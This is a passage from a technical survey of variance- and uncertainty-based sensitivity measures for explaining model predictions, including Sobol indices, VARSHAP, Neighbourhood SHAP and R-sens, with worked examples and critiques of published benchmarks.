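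$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[f_j(X_j)]}{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[f(X) \mid \text{all features except } j]\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}.$$

In the example, $\varepsilon_2$ is the part due to $x_2$ alone and $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ is the interaction. So $x_2$ alone accounts for 80% of the variance, the interaction for 20%, and $x_1$ alone for none of it. The total indices are 20% for $x_1$ and 100% for $x_2$. They sum to more than 100% because each total includes the whole interaction.

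To estimate the total index $T_j$, we draw an input, then redraw feature $j$ and keep the rest. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs equals the numerator of $T_j$. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) credits this formula to Sobol and Jansen. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models without derivatives.

### Averaging squared slopes

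Where derivatives are available, a cheaper measure is their average square over the neighbourhood:

$$\nu_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X)\right)^2\right].$$

The slope of $x_1x_2$ in $x_1$ is $X_2$, whose mean square is 0.25, and the slope in $x_2$ is $X_1$, whose mean square is 1.25. Each mean square is the square of the average slope plus the variance of the slope, which gives 0 + 0.25 for $x_1$ and 1 + 0.25 for $x_2$. The average slope in $x_1$ is zero because its positive and negative values cancel. SmoothGrad estimates only the average slope, so it would score $x_1$ at zero and miss the variation.

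The mean squared derivative also limits the total Sobol index. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, start from a general fact about functions of one variable: if a function averages zero, its mean square is at most a constant $C$ times the mean square of its derivative. The constant depends only on the distribution of the variable, and for Gaussian noise it equals the noise variance. Now take the part of $f$ that involves feature $j$, hold the other features fixed, apply the inequality, and average over the other features. The result is

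$$T_j \le \frac{C\,\nu_j}{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}.$$

In the example, the bounds are 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.3125 = 20% and 0.25 × 1.25 / 0.3125 = 100%. Both are exact because $x_1x_2$ is linear in each feature while the other stays fixed. Engineers use the bound to screen features. If it falls below 5%, say, they can ignore the feature without estimating its Sobol index.

A large bound is less informative. For the rippled function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, nearly all of the output variance of 0.25 comes from the straight line. The mean squared derivative is 51, of which the ripple contributes 50, so the bound is 51 times the true index of 1. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that for highly non-linear models, ranking features by mean squared derivative can differ greatly from ranking them by total index. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity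 Analysis* (2024) notes that for some heavy-tailed distributions no finite constant exists.

The scale of the features also matters. Roustant and colleagues use the example of $x_1 + x_2$ with two standard normal features, where each total index equals its bound of ½. Expressing each feature as its percentile leaves the total indices at ½ but makes the mean squared derivatives infinite, because a tiny change in percentile near either end of the scale corresponds to a very large change in the feature.

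The bound fails for decision trees because it requires a function that changes continuously. A tree's output is flat between jumps, so every derivative that exists is zero, even for the features that cause all the variance.

### VARSHAP

VARSHAP, which Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, introduced, divides the local variance by SHAP's rule. SHAP averages the change in output as features switch from baseline values to their actual values. VARSHAP starts with every feature varying around the input, fixes them one at a time at their actual values, and credits each with the resulting fall in variance. Let $V(S)$ be the variance of the output when the features in $S$ stay at their values in $x$ and the rest vary. The score of feature $j$ is

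$$\Phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[V(S) - V(S\cup\{j\})\big].$$

(The main text of Gajewski and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the same scores negative. Their appendix uses the order shown here.)

With two features, there are four variances to compute. The variance is 0.3125 when both features vary. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 leaves $\varepsilon_2$ as the output, with variance 0.25. Fixing $x_2$ at 0, with or without fixing $x_1$, makes the output constant, so the variance is 0. Fixing $x_1$ reduces the variance by 0.0625 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.03125. Fixing $x_2$ reduces the variance by 0.3125 if it comes first and by 0.25 if it comes second, so its score is 0.28125. The two scores add up to the whole local variance, 0.3125.

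VARSHAP fixes a feature at its actual value, so its scores can be negative, unlike Sobol indices, which average over the values the feature might take. Fixing an influential feature can raise the variance, although Gajewski and colleagues reason that it should reduce it. For $(1 - x_1^2)\,x_2$ at $(0,0)$ with the same noise, fixing $x_1$ at 0 raises the variance from 0.17 to 0.25, because $x_2$ has its strongest effect when $x_1 = 0$. The score of $x_1$ is −0.04. This means only that the output varies more once $x_1$ is known, though it could be misread as a harmful or opposing effect on the output.

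#### The argument for variance

Gajewski and colleagues argue that variance is the only reasonable choice of payoff. Adding a constant to every output should not change the scores, so the payoff can depend only on how the outputs deviate from their local mean. They take it to be the average of some continuous function $d$ of the deviation and impose three conditions:

- $d(0) = 0$, so that no change in output means no credit.
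- $d(-z) = d(z)$, so that rises and falls count equally.
- $\mathbb{E}[d(A+B)] = \mathbb{E}[d(A)] + \mathbb{E}[d(B)]$ for independent deviations $A$ and $B$ that average zero.

To see what these conditions imply, let $A$ be $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability and $B$ be $t$ or $-t$. The third condition becomes

$$\frac{d(s+t) + d(s-t)}{2} = d(s) + d(t).$$

Setting $s = t$ gives $d(2t) = 4d(t)$, and repeating the step gives $d(kt) = k^2 d(t)$ for every whole number $k$. This extends to fractions and, by continuity, to all real numbers. If we set the scale by $d(1) = 1$, the only solution is $d(z) = z^2$, and its average is the variance.

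The proof is sound, but it assumes that the measure is an average of some function of the deviation, which shift invariance doesn't require. The gap between the highest and lowest output is also unaffected by adding a constant, and it isn't such an average. The second condition treats increases and decreases in the output alike. Without it, $d(z) = z^3$ would also be allowed, since it satisfies all the other conditions. Anyone who cares whether a feature raises or lowers the output has reason to reject the second condition.

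The third condition makes VARSHAP satisfy linearity. In a model without interactions, each feature's score is the variance of its own function. VARSHAP doesn't satisfy completeness, because its scores add up to a variance rather than a difference between two outputs.

#### Patient groups and irrelevant features

VARSHAP's noise is Gaussian, centred on the input and independent across features. Its variance for feature $j$ is $\alpha s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data and $\alpha$ sets the width. In a linear model the feature's score is $w_j^2\,\alpha s_j^2$, which is $\alpha$ times the square of the rescaled slope from the previous section. VARSHAP therefore ranks the features of a linear model in the same order as the magnitudes of their rescaled slopes, but squaring makes the ratios between scores larger.

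To test whether explanations stay local, Gajewski and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients in group A and 5,000 each in groups B and C, with two measurements per patient. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome was $X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In the second, only the rule for group C changed, to $X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$. The test patient, at $(0,0)$, was in the centre of group A, so the rule around this patient was the same in both datasets.

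SHAP gave both features positive scores in the first dataset. In the second, the score of $X_1$ rose and that of $X_2$ turned negative. VARSHAP and LIME gave nearly the same scores in both. The pattern was the same for a trained neural network and for the exact formula, so imperfect training was not the cause. Gajewski and colleagues call SHAP's behaviour an inherent flaw, and it is one if the reader wants to know how the model behaves near this patient. But SHAP compares the patient with the whole population, which differed between the two datasets.

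The second test used the outcome $|X_1 + X_2|$ and a third, irrelevant feature, with the test input near the kink where $X_1 + X_2 = 0$. VARSHAP and SHAP gave the irrelevant feature scores near zero, while LIME gave it a substantial score, even when the model was the exact formula. Gajewski and colleagues attribute this to LIME's assumption that the model is locally linear. That explanation may be incomplete. Too few samples could also produce the error, because a linear fit to enough samples, drawn and weighted independently for each feature, would give the irrelevant feature a weight near zero.

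#### The benchmark

The larger comparison covered three datasets (small images of handwritten digits, wine quality, and measurements of Parkinson's patients), with two neural networks and a random forest for each. Twelve tests ranked eight versions of the methods, where 1 is the best rank. VARSHAP had average ranks of 3.39, 3.39 and 3.64 at its three width settings. KernelSHAP, the regression-based estimate of SHAP values, averaged 3.74 with reference values from the data and 4.86 with a baseline of zeros. The LIME versions averaged between 5.51 and 5.81.

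VARSHAP came first in none of the six tests of faithfulness, which check whether the features with high scores matter to the model, so its lead doesn't come from them. KernelSHAP with data references came first in all three tests that replaced features with random values, and LIME came first in all three that replaced them with black. These rankings reflect the tests as much as the methods, since KernelSHAP fell from the top to near the bottom when only the replacement value changed.

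VARSHAP led two of the three robustness tests but took the bottom three places in the third. It also led all three complexity tests, which favor explanations that concentrate on few features. Squaring automatically helps on these tests because it turns slopes of 1 and 0.2 into scores of 1 and 0.04, so the explanation looks simpler even though the model is no simpler. The widest setting, 1.0, tied for the best average, but it adds noise as large as a feature's spread over the whole training set, so it is hardly local.

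### Comparing an input with similar cases

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) describes Neighbourhood SHAP, which divides the model's output among the features as SHAP does, but compares the input mainly with similar cases instead of the whole population. It takes reference cases from the data and weights each by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the case's distance from the input. The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the weighted average output. With a very large $\sigma$, the result is ordinary SHAP. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the scores do too, because the input is then compared only with itself.

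One of their examples is a function that equals $2x_2^2$ when $x_1 > 0$ and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2 = 2$, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ crosses zero. The slope in $x_1$ is zero on both sides, even right next to the jump. SHAP and LIME give $x_1$ a score of the same size at every distance from the jump, while Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a smaller score the farther away the jump is, as someone asking about nearby changes would want.

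Yet a local baseline doesn't turn SHAP into a measure of sensitivity. In a linear model, Neighbourhood SHAP gives feature $j$ a score of $w_j$ times the difference between $x_j$ and its local average. If the neighbours are spread evenly around the input, that difference is zero, whatever the slope. The same happens in the running example:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | 0 | 1 |
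| First-order Sobol index | 0% | 80% |
| Total Sobol index | 20% | 100% |
| Mean squared derivative | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| VARSHAP | 0.03125 | 0.28125 |
| Neighbourhood SHAP, evenly spread neighbours | 0 | 0 |

In real data, an input's neighbours are rarely spread evenly around it, and the sign of a score depends on which side most of them lie. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain a model's prediction of bicycle rentals on a hot day, when the normalised temperature was 0.82 and the median was 0.50. Ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive score, but Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow width gives it a negative one. In the data, rentals rise with temperature overall (a correlation of 0.47) but fall very slightly among days within 0.05 of this one (−0.08). So the negative score plausibly means that a bit more heat reduces rentals. This reading assumes that most similar days were cooler, as one would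 expect near the hot end of the range. If most were warmer, a negative score would mean that a bit more heat increases rentals.

### Masking parts of an image

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) creates the spread for images by fading parts of the picture. The method divides the image into an 11 × 11 grid and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each patch. A patch stays intact at 1, takes a baseline colour such as black at 0, and is a blend of the two in between. The total Sobol index of a patch measures how much of the variation in the class score depends on that patch.

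The original image lies at a corner of this neighbourhood, where every number is 1, and the average sample is half faded. The method is therefore more like attribution from a baseline than like making small changes around the input. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,0)$ with a baseline of zeros, the outputs would have no variance, because $x_2$ already has its baseline value.

Fel and colleagues tested the maps by greying out the highest-scoring pixels first and averaging the network's score for the class as more pixels were removed. A lower average is better. On 2,000 photographs and one standard network, total Sobol indices scored 0.121, integrated gradients 0.123, plain gradient maps 0.174 and random deletion 0.235. First-order indices did worse than total indices, at 0.170, so interactions between patches evidently mattered. On the other three networks, integrated gradients did better than the Sobol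 maps. The test masks pixels, which favours methods that measure the effect of masking.

Masking half of an input changes a sentence much more than it changes a photograph. On film reviews, Fel and colleagues found that removing one word at a time explained the language model BERT's predictions better than total Sobol indices did, scoring 0.531 against 0.662 (lower is better). The Sobol masks removed half the words on average, often including those that had supported the prediction. With masks that removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527.

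### Recovering the direction

$x_1x_2$ and $-x_1x_2$ have the same variance. An applicant can learn from Sobol indices, mean squared derivatives or VARSHAP that income matters to her predicted risk, but not whether more income would lower it.

Fel and colleagues restore a sign by checking whether the class score falls or rises when they blank out a patch. They tested whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the right object in photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and the signed version did better in three of four comparisons. It did worse on the deletion test, scoring 0.145 against 0.121, where lower is better. The sign also gives the direction of the effect of removing a patch completely, which can differ from that of a small change.

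With Gaussian noise, the same samples give a better answer, the average slope in the neighbourhood, which equals the covariance between a feature's noise and the output divided by the noise variance. In the example this slope is 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, and computing it takes no further runs of the model. Reporting the slope next to the variance would show both how much a feature matters and in which direction it acts on average.

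### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

The shares of variance can change greatly with the width of the noise. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,0)$, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^4$. The interaction's share is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, 20% at 0.5 and 80% at 2. Because $x_1$ contributes only through the interaction, an analyst could make it look negligible or important by choosing the width.

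The variance also depends on the noise width when a function saturates. The function that rises to 1 and then stays flat has almost no variance around $x = 2$ when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, but a variance of 0.07 when the standard deviation is 1. As with SmoothGrad, the width should match the size of change the user cares about. VARSHAP instead bases it on the spread of the training data, which may be much larger or smaller.

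Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest plotting the scores over a range of widths. This takes little extra compute for Neighbourhood SHAP, because a new width only changes the weights on outputs already computed, whereas Gaussian noise usually requires new model runs. If the width is narrow, a few cases carry most of the weight in sparse regions, and the scores become unreliable. As a possible safeguard, they propose choosing the width so that the nearest 25% of cases get no more than 75% of the weight.

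### Unrealistic inputs

Adding noise to each feature independently doesn't preserve the relations between features, so a small change to each one can produce an unusually large change in a combination of them. Suppose a bank records this month's and last month's credit scores, with a correlation of 0.99. In units of one standard deviation of the scores, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.14. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each score changes the difference by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.42, three times the usual size. Most of the perturbed applicants would have a sudden jump or drop in credit score, and the training data may include few such people.

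Gajewski and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest drawing the noise conditionally, so that it respects the correlations. But VARSHAP can then credit features that the model ignores. Suppose the model uses this month's score and ignores last month's. Because the two scores are so closely correlated, fixing last month's score removes 98% of the variance if it is fixed first and none if it is fixed second. VARSHAP averages the two orders, so it would credit the ignored feature with 49% of the variance. The analyst has to choose between running the model on inputs that wouldn't occur and crediting features that it doesn't use.

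Neighbourhood SHAP is a compromise that still mixes values from different cases, but uses similar ones, so the mixtures stay closer to real cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate this with data on a ring. Mixing the coordinates of two distant points usually gives a point off the ring, whereas mixing those of two neighbours gives a point close to it. In their experiments, classifiers trained to tell real cases from mixtures did worse as the neighbourhood narrowed.

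Staying close to real data also makes the explanation harder to manipulate. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone when an input looked real, and from an unrelated column when it looked artificial. Averaged over ten people, Neighbourhood SHAP gave race a larger share of the total attribution than KernelSHAP did. This protection weakens when there are many features, because distance is then a poor measure of how similar two cases are. A narrow neighbourhood width also improved local accuracy less on datasets with more features.

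### The cost of sampling

Estimating all the first-order and total indices of $p$ features takes two sets of $N$ random inputs, plus one more set for each feature, or $N(p+2)$ model runs. According to *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* (2014), $N$ is typically between 1,000 and 10,000, so a single explanation with 20 features would take 22,000 to 220,000 runs. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) describes a design that uses evenly spread samples and needs only $2N$ runs for the indices of single features, however many features there are.

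Mean squared derivatives avoid most of the growth in computation as features are added. Kucherenko and Iooss report that calculating all the derivatives by back-propagation takes at most four to six times as much computation as one model run. A thousand gradients therefore take no more computation than about 6,000 runs, whether the model has 20 features or 20,000.

The computation for exact VARSHAP scores grows fastest with the number of features, because it requires a separate variance for every set of fixed features, and 20 features form more than a million sets. Gajewski and colleagues approximated the scores by regression, as KernelSHAP does, and their full benchmark still took about 1,000 hours of processor time.

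Fel and colleagues limited the computation by treating each patch as one feature and using only 32 samples per set, which comes to 3,936 runs per image. Half as many runs gave nearly the same deletion score, 0.123, but an eighth as many gave a worse 0.151. The full method took 6.4 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 0.03 seconds for a gradient map. Larger patches would reduce the number of runs further but make the map coarser.

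## Which features change the model's uncertainty near an input?

Uncertainty sensitivity is how fast a model's predictive uncertainty changes with a feature. It can be large even where the prediction barely changes. For example, a bank's model might predict the same risk for applicants with two and twenty years of credit history, but with much higher uncertainty for those with two.

### Differentiating both kinds of uncertainty

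Depeweg and colleagues use Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. Drawing a value for every weight gives one plausible network. Their networks also take an extra random input $z$, called a latent variable, which represents whatever the recorded features leave out. Disagreement between plausible networks measures epistemic uncertainty, and variation in a single network's output as $z$ changes measures aleatoric uncertainty.

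For a given input $x$, the method has four steps:

1. Draw one set of weights $W$, hold it fixed, and run the network with 200 random values of $z$.
2. Record the mean and the variance of the 200 outputs.
3. Repeat for 200 sets of weights. The standard deviation of the 200 means estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the square root of the average variance estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.
4. Differentiate both estimates with respect to each feature.

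In symbols, the two quantities to differentiate are

$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}(x) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_W\big[\mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z;W)]\big]}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{ale}}(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}_z[f(x,z;W)]\big]}.$$

The squares of the two uncertainties add up to the total variance, by the law of total variance. Taking square roots puts both in the units of the output, so their slopes can be compared with the slope of the mean prediction. Each input takes 40,000 runs of the network.

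Working out the epistemic slope shows what it depends on. Let $\mu_W(x)$ be the mean output of the network with weights $W$. The derivative of a variance is twice a covariance, so

$$\frac{\partial \sigma_{\text{epi}}}{\partial x_j} = \mathrm{Corr}_W\!\left[\mu_W,\, \frac{\partial \mu_W}{\partial x_j}\right] \times \mathrm{SD}_W\!\left[\frac{\partial \mu_W}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

Suppose three networks predict 1, 2 and 3, and have slopes of 0, 1 and 2 in some feature. Raising the feature by 0.1 changes the predictions to 1, 2.1 and 3.2, which increases their standard deviation from 0.82 to 0.90. If the slopes were 2, 1 and 0 instead, the same change would reduce the standard deviation to 0.73. The average slope is 1 in both cases, so the slope of the mean prediction doesn't show whether uncertainty rises or falls.

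Depeweg and colleagues average the absolute values of these slopes over the test inputs, as they do for the slope of the output. The average doesn't show whether raising a feature makes the model more or less certain, or at which inputs. An explanation of a single prediction would keep the signed slopes at that input, which also show which way to change the features to look for a more certain input.

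### Tests on artificial and real data

The method's first test was an artificial problem with known noise:

$$y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3\,|\cos(x_2/2)|\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Here $x_1$ sets the average outcome and $x_2$ sets the amount of noise. Depeweg and colleagues drew 500 cases, with $x_2$ spread evenly between −4 and 4. Values of $x_1$ thin out towards the high end, so half the cases have $x_1$ below −2.6 and only about 25 have $x_1$ above 2. A good method should therefore link epistemic uncertainty to $x_1$, because the amount of data varies with $x_1$, and aleatoric uncertainty to $x_2$, as the scores did. The problem is easy, though, because each feature affects only one kind of uncertainty.

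The same formula shows that uncertainty can be high where its slope is low. The standard deviation of the noise peaks at 3 when $x_2 = 0$, where its slope is zero. At $x_2 = 3$ the standard deviation is only 0.21, but its slope is −1.5, close to the steepest possible. The slope at $x_2 = 0$ therefore doesn't explain why the prediction there is uncertain, just as a gradient doesn't show the contribution of a saturated feature because it is zero there.

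Depeweg and colleagues then trained networks on eight public regression datasets, including house prices, concrete strength and wine quality. Aleatoric slopes were the largest in some datasets and epistemic slopes in others. They consider this plausible because the datasets range in size from 506 cases for house prices to 45,730 for protein structure. In data from a power plant, temperature and ambient pressure had the largest aleatoric slopes. Depeweg and colleagues suggest that both affect combustion in complex ways that the recorded features only partly capture. Nobody knows the true noise in these datasets, so these explanations are plausible but unconfirmed.

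They recommend monitoring features with high epistemic slopes to keep their values where the model is confident. A high aleatoric slope suggests that the feature interacts with something unmeasured, so more refined measurements might help. They acknowledge that the method considers each feature in isolation. The slopes may therefore describe unrealistic changes when features are closely correlated, such as the two monthly credit scores in the earlier example.

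### Two features that never changed

Depeweg and colleagues trained a network to predict the decay of the compressor in a naval vessel's gas turbine. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor had little effect on the prediction but high epistemic slopes. Both features had a single value throughout the dataset. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the network did not learn any effect from them, but becomes highly uncertain if either value changes.

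The spread of slopes across networks accounts for most of this. If a feature never changes in the training data, the data can't determine its weight, because the network's other parameters can compensate for its constant effect. Plausible networks then have very different slopes in that feature. These slopes average about zero, so changing the feature hardly changes the mean prediction, but $\mathrm{SD}_W$ in the formula above is large.

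But the epistemic slope also depends on the correlation. If uncertainty increases whether the temperature rises or falls, the constant value is a minimum, and the slope at a smooth minimum is zero, so something else must contribute to the high scores. It may be sampling error, since 200 random networks give chance correlations of about 0.07, and averaging absolute values prevents them from cancelling. Another possible cause is that the method treats all weights as independent. In a linear model, this assumption places the minimum uncertainty at a feature value of zero, wherever the data lie.

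The warning is still right, because the training data contain no information about other temperatures. Comparing the epistemic uncertainty before and after a realistic change in temperature is a more reliable way to detect the problem.

### R-sens: how fast the whole prediction changes

Depeweg and colleagues give three slopes per feature, one for the mean and one for each of the two uncertainties. *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences* (Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari, 2019) instead proposes a single score per feature, R-sens, which measures how fast the whole predictive distribution changes as that feature changes.

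Suppose the prediction is a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, which change at rates $m'$ and $s'$ as one feature rises. After a small step $h$, the mean is $m + m'h$ and the standard deviation is $s + s'h$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is

$$D(h) = \ln\frac{s+s'h}{s} + \frac{s^2 + (m'h)^2}{2(s+s'h)^2} - \frac{1}{2} \;\approx\; \frac{h^2}{2}\cdot\frac{m'^2 + 2s'^2}{s^2}.$$

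The divergence is zero at $h = 0$ and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero and the leading term is proportional to $h^2$. Doubling the divergence, taking the square root and dividing by the step gives a rate that no longer depends on $h$:

$$\text{R-sens} = \sqrt{\frac{m'^2 + 2s'^2}{s^2}}.$$

If $m' = 2$ and $s' = 0$, R-sens is 4 when $s = 0.5$ and 1 when $s = 2$. The mean changes equally fast in both cases, but the change is easier to notice when the spread is narrow. Paananen and colleagues derive R-sens from the Rényi divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Choosing a different divergence from this family multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of features stays the same.

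A linear regression on ten simulated cases illustrates both terms, with a true weight of 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. R-sens for $x_1$ is lower towards the edges of the data, where the predictions are less certain. For $x_2$, the estimated weight is close to zero but R-sens is not, because the uncertainty still changes as $x_2$ moves away from the data. As the number of cases grows, this effect vanishes and R-sens becomes proportional to the absolute weight.

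R-sens combines changes in the mean and the spread into one score, so it can't show which is changing. With $s = 1$, it is 1.41 both when the mean changes at a rate of 1.41 and the spread is constant, and when the spread changes at a rate of 1 and the mean is constant. Someone who wants to raise the output needs to know which is changing and in which direction, but squaring removes the signs. R-sens also doesn't separate noise from ignorance, because $s$ includes both. A feature with a well-established effect on a very noisy outcome therefore gets a low score.

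For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the formula becomes $|p'|/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The denominator shrinks as a classifier becomes confident, which partly offsets the shrinking slope. In the earlier two-class example, where the slope of the probability fell a hundredfold between $x = 0$ and $x = 3$, R-sens falls only tenfold, from 1 to 0.1. But R-sens here depends only on $p$ and its slope, so an ensemble whose members all predict 50% gets the same score as one in which half predict 0% and half predict 100%, if the average changes equally fast.

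R-sens also needs a formula for the predictive distribution and derivatives of its parameters. Gaussian processes, which model a probability distribution over functions, usually meet this requirement exactly or approximately. If only the derivatives are missing, one can instead compute the divergence for a small finite step, but has to choose the step. Paananen and colleagues warn that the scores may be misleading if the model's uncertainty estimates are poor, and consider R-sens most useful when there are few observations.

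### R-sens against SHAP

To compare R-sens with other methods, Paananen and colleagues simulated 200 cases with ten features. The outcome was a sum of ten effects of the same shape, with strengths from 1 to 10, plus noise. They used each method to rank the features by strength. Some methods give a single score for the dataset, while others give local scores, which they averaged over the cases before ranking. The experiment therefore tests global rankings and provides little evidence of how well R-sens explains one prediction.

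They didn't train a model for this experiment. In one version, they used the true function as the mean prediction and let the predictive variance grow with distance from the centre of the data. In the other, "imperfect" version, they multiplied each effect by $1 + b|x|^3$, where $b$ was a random number, typically about 0.016. This makes the prediction wrong mainly at the edges of the data, where they had already set the uncertainty high. The test therefore strongly favours R-sens, which discounts uncertain predictions.

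The table shows how much larger the ranking error was with two other methods than with R-sens, averaged over 500 repetitions. The mean absolute slope is R-sens without the uncertainty. The errors appear to be totals over the ten features, since some are too large to be averages. On that scale a random ranking has an error of 33.

| Shape of each effect | SHAP, true model | Mean absolute slope, true model | SHAP, imperfect model | Mean absolute slope, imperfect model |
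|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| $x^3$ | 10.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| $x + \cos 3x$ | 1.7 | −0.1 | 23.4 | 2.6 |
| $\sin 3x$ | 0.4 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 2.1 |
| $x\exp(-x)$ | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| $\exp(-x^2)$ | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

SHAP did worse than R-sens in all twelve comparisons. Most of the gap comes from using attributions instead of slopes. In the imperfect linear case, ranking by plain slopes removes 17.5 of the 20.1 points, and accounting for uncertainty removes the other 2.6. For a linear effect, the built-in error affects SHAP scores in proportion to $x^4$ but slopes only in proportion to $|x|^3$, so a few extreme cases distort the SHAP ranking more.

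Even with the true linear model, effect strengths are harder to recover from SHAP scores than from slopes. The slope of each effect is exactly its strength, whereas the average size of a SHAP score also depends on how widely the feature's values are spread in the sample.

Other measures had lower errors than R-sens in several cases. With the true model and the shape $x\exp(-x)$, the error was 16.5 points lower for a measure based on partial dependence, which averages the output over the other features and records how much it still varies. In the same case, the error was 4.6 points lower for a measure based on the variance of the mean prediction. The variance-based measure was also better than R-sens with the imperfect model, by 4.4 points for $x^3$ and 2.7 for $x\exp(-x)$. Plain slopes were very slightly better than R-sens for $x + \cos 3x$ with the true model.

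The large margins also depend on how the features were distributed. The table uses a heavy-tailed distribution, in which about three of a feature's 200 values lie more than 5 units from the centre. At that distance, the imperfect model typically overstates an effect threefold. When Paananen and colleagues drew the features from a normal distribution, SHAP's disadvantage in the imperfect linear case shrank from 20.1 to 1.3, and that of plain slopes from 2.6 to 0.2. With a mixture of two normal distributions, SHAP matched R-sens, and four other measures did slightly better than R-sens.

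In real data on concrete strength and bicycle rentals, a version of R-sens for interactions between two features found useful interactions about as well as ordinary second derivatives did. In a simulation with few cases, it gave higher scores to nonexistent interactions than second derivatives did. Taking account of uncertainty therefore had no clear benefit for interactions.

A small experiment on images suggests the opposite. In *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024) trained a network on handwritten 0s, 6s and 8s and added Gaussian noise to every pixel. They then adjusted each pixel's noise, favouring more noise as long as the classification didn't suffer much. The classifier is most sensitive to the pixels that tolerate little noise. The resulting sensitivity maps had fewer stray pixels when the network's last layer had a distribution over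 its weights than when all weights were fixed. The evidence is a few example maps, and a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

Depeweg's separate slopes are useful only if the estimates really separate noise from ignorance. This is difficult because ordinary training data contain one outcome per input. If the model gives every applicant in a group a 50% chance of default, we can't tell from one outcome per applicant whether each really has a 50% chance, or whether half are certain to default and half are certain not to.

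Two independent outcomes per applicant would distinguish a group whose outcomes are certain from one where everyone's chance is 50%. The two outcomes would always agree in the first group, but only half the time in the second. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) builds a method on such pairs and concludes that, without assumptions about how the data arise, a model trained on single outcomes can estimate only the total uncertainty. Bayesian networks make such assumptions when they specify which functions are plausible, so how well they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty depends on those assumptions.

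#### How bias turns into noise

A poorly fitted model can also mistake its own error for noise. Suppose a network predicts a mean $\hat m(x)$ and a variance, while the true mean is $m^*(x)$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma^2(x)$. The variance that fits the data best is the average squared distance between the outcomes and the network's mean:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(m^*(x) - \hat m(x)\big)^2.$$

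Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate this on artificial data with a wiggly curve and almost no noise on the left, and a simple curve with much more noise on the right. At $x = 0.2$, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, but if the predicted mean is off by 0.5 there, the best-fitting standard deviation is 0.50. Every network in the ensemble they trained on these data smoothed over the wiggles. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate on the left was therefore too high, but its epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks agreed.

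The variance split of Depeweg and colleagues has the same weakness. A feature could get a high aleatoric slope merely because the model fits worse as the feature's value rises. Measuring additional variables, as they recommend, might then help little, while a better-trained model would remove the apparent noise. Depeweg and colleagues chose the size of each network by its performance on test data to limit underfitting, but that may not be enough. Jiménez and colleagues argue that the usual constraints on training cause such errors even when the network is flexible enough to represent the true function.

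They also point out that epistemic estimates tend to omit part of the variation. Ensemble members usually have different random starting points but share the same training data, so their disagreement doesn't show how much the predictions would have changed with a different training sample.

#### Estimates that rise and fall together

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often strongly correlated. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 91% between them for a Bayesian network. *Position* (2025), a position paper about language-model agents, describes an almost perfect correlation in an ensemble trained on a large collection of photographs. In that ensemble, the two estimates were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is usually a task for epistemic estimates, and at predicting where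 human annotators disagree, which is usually a task for aleatoric ones.

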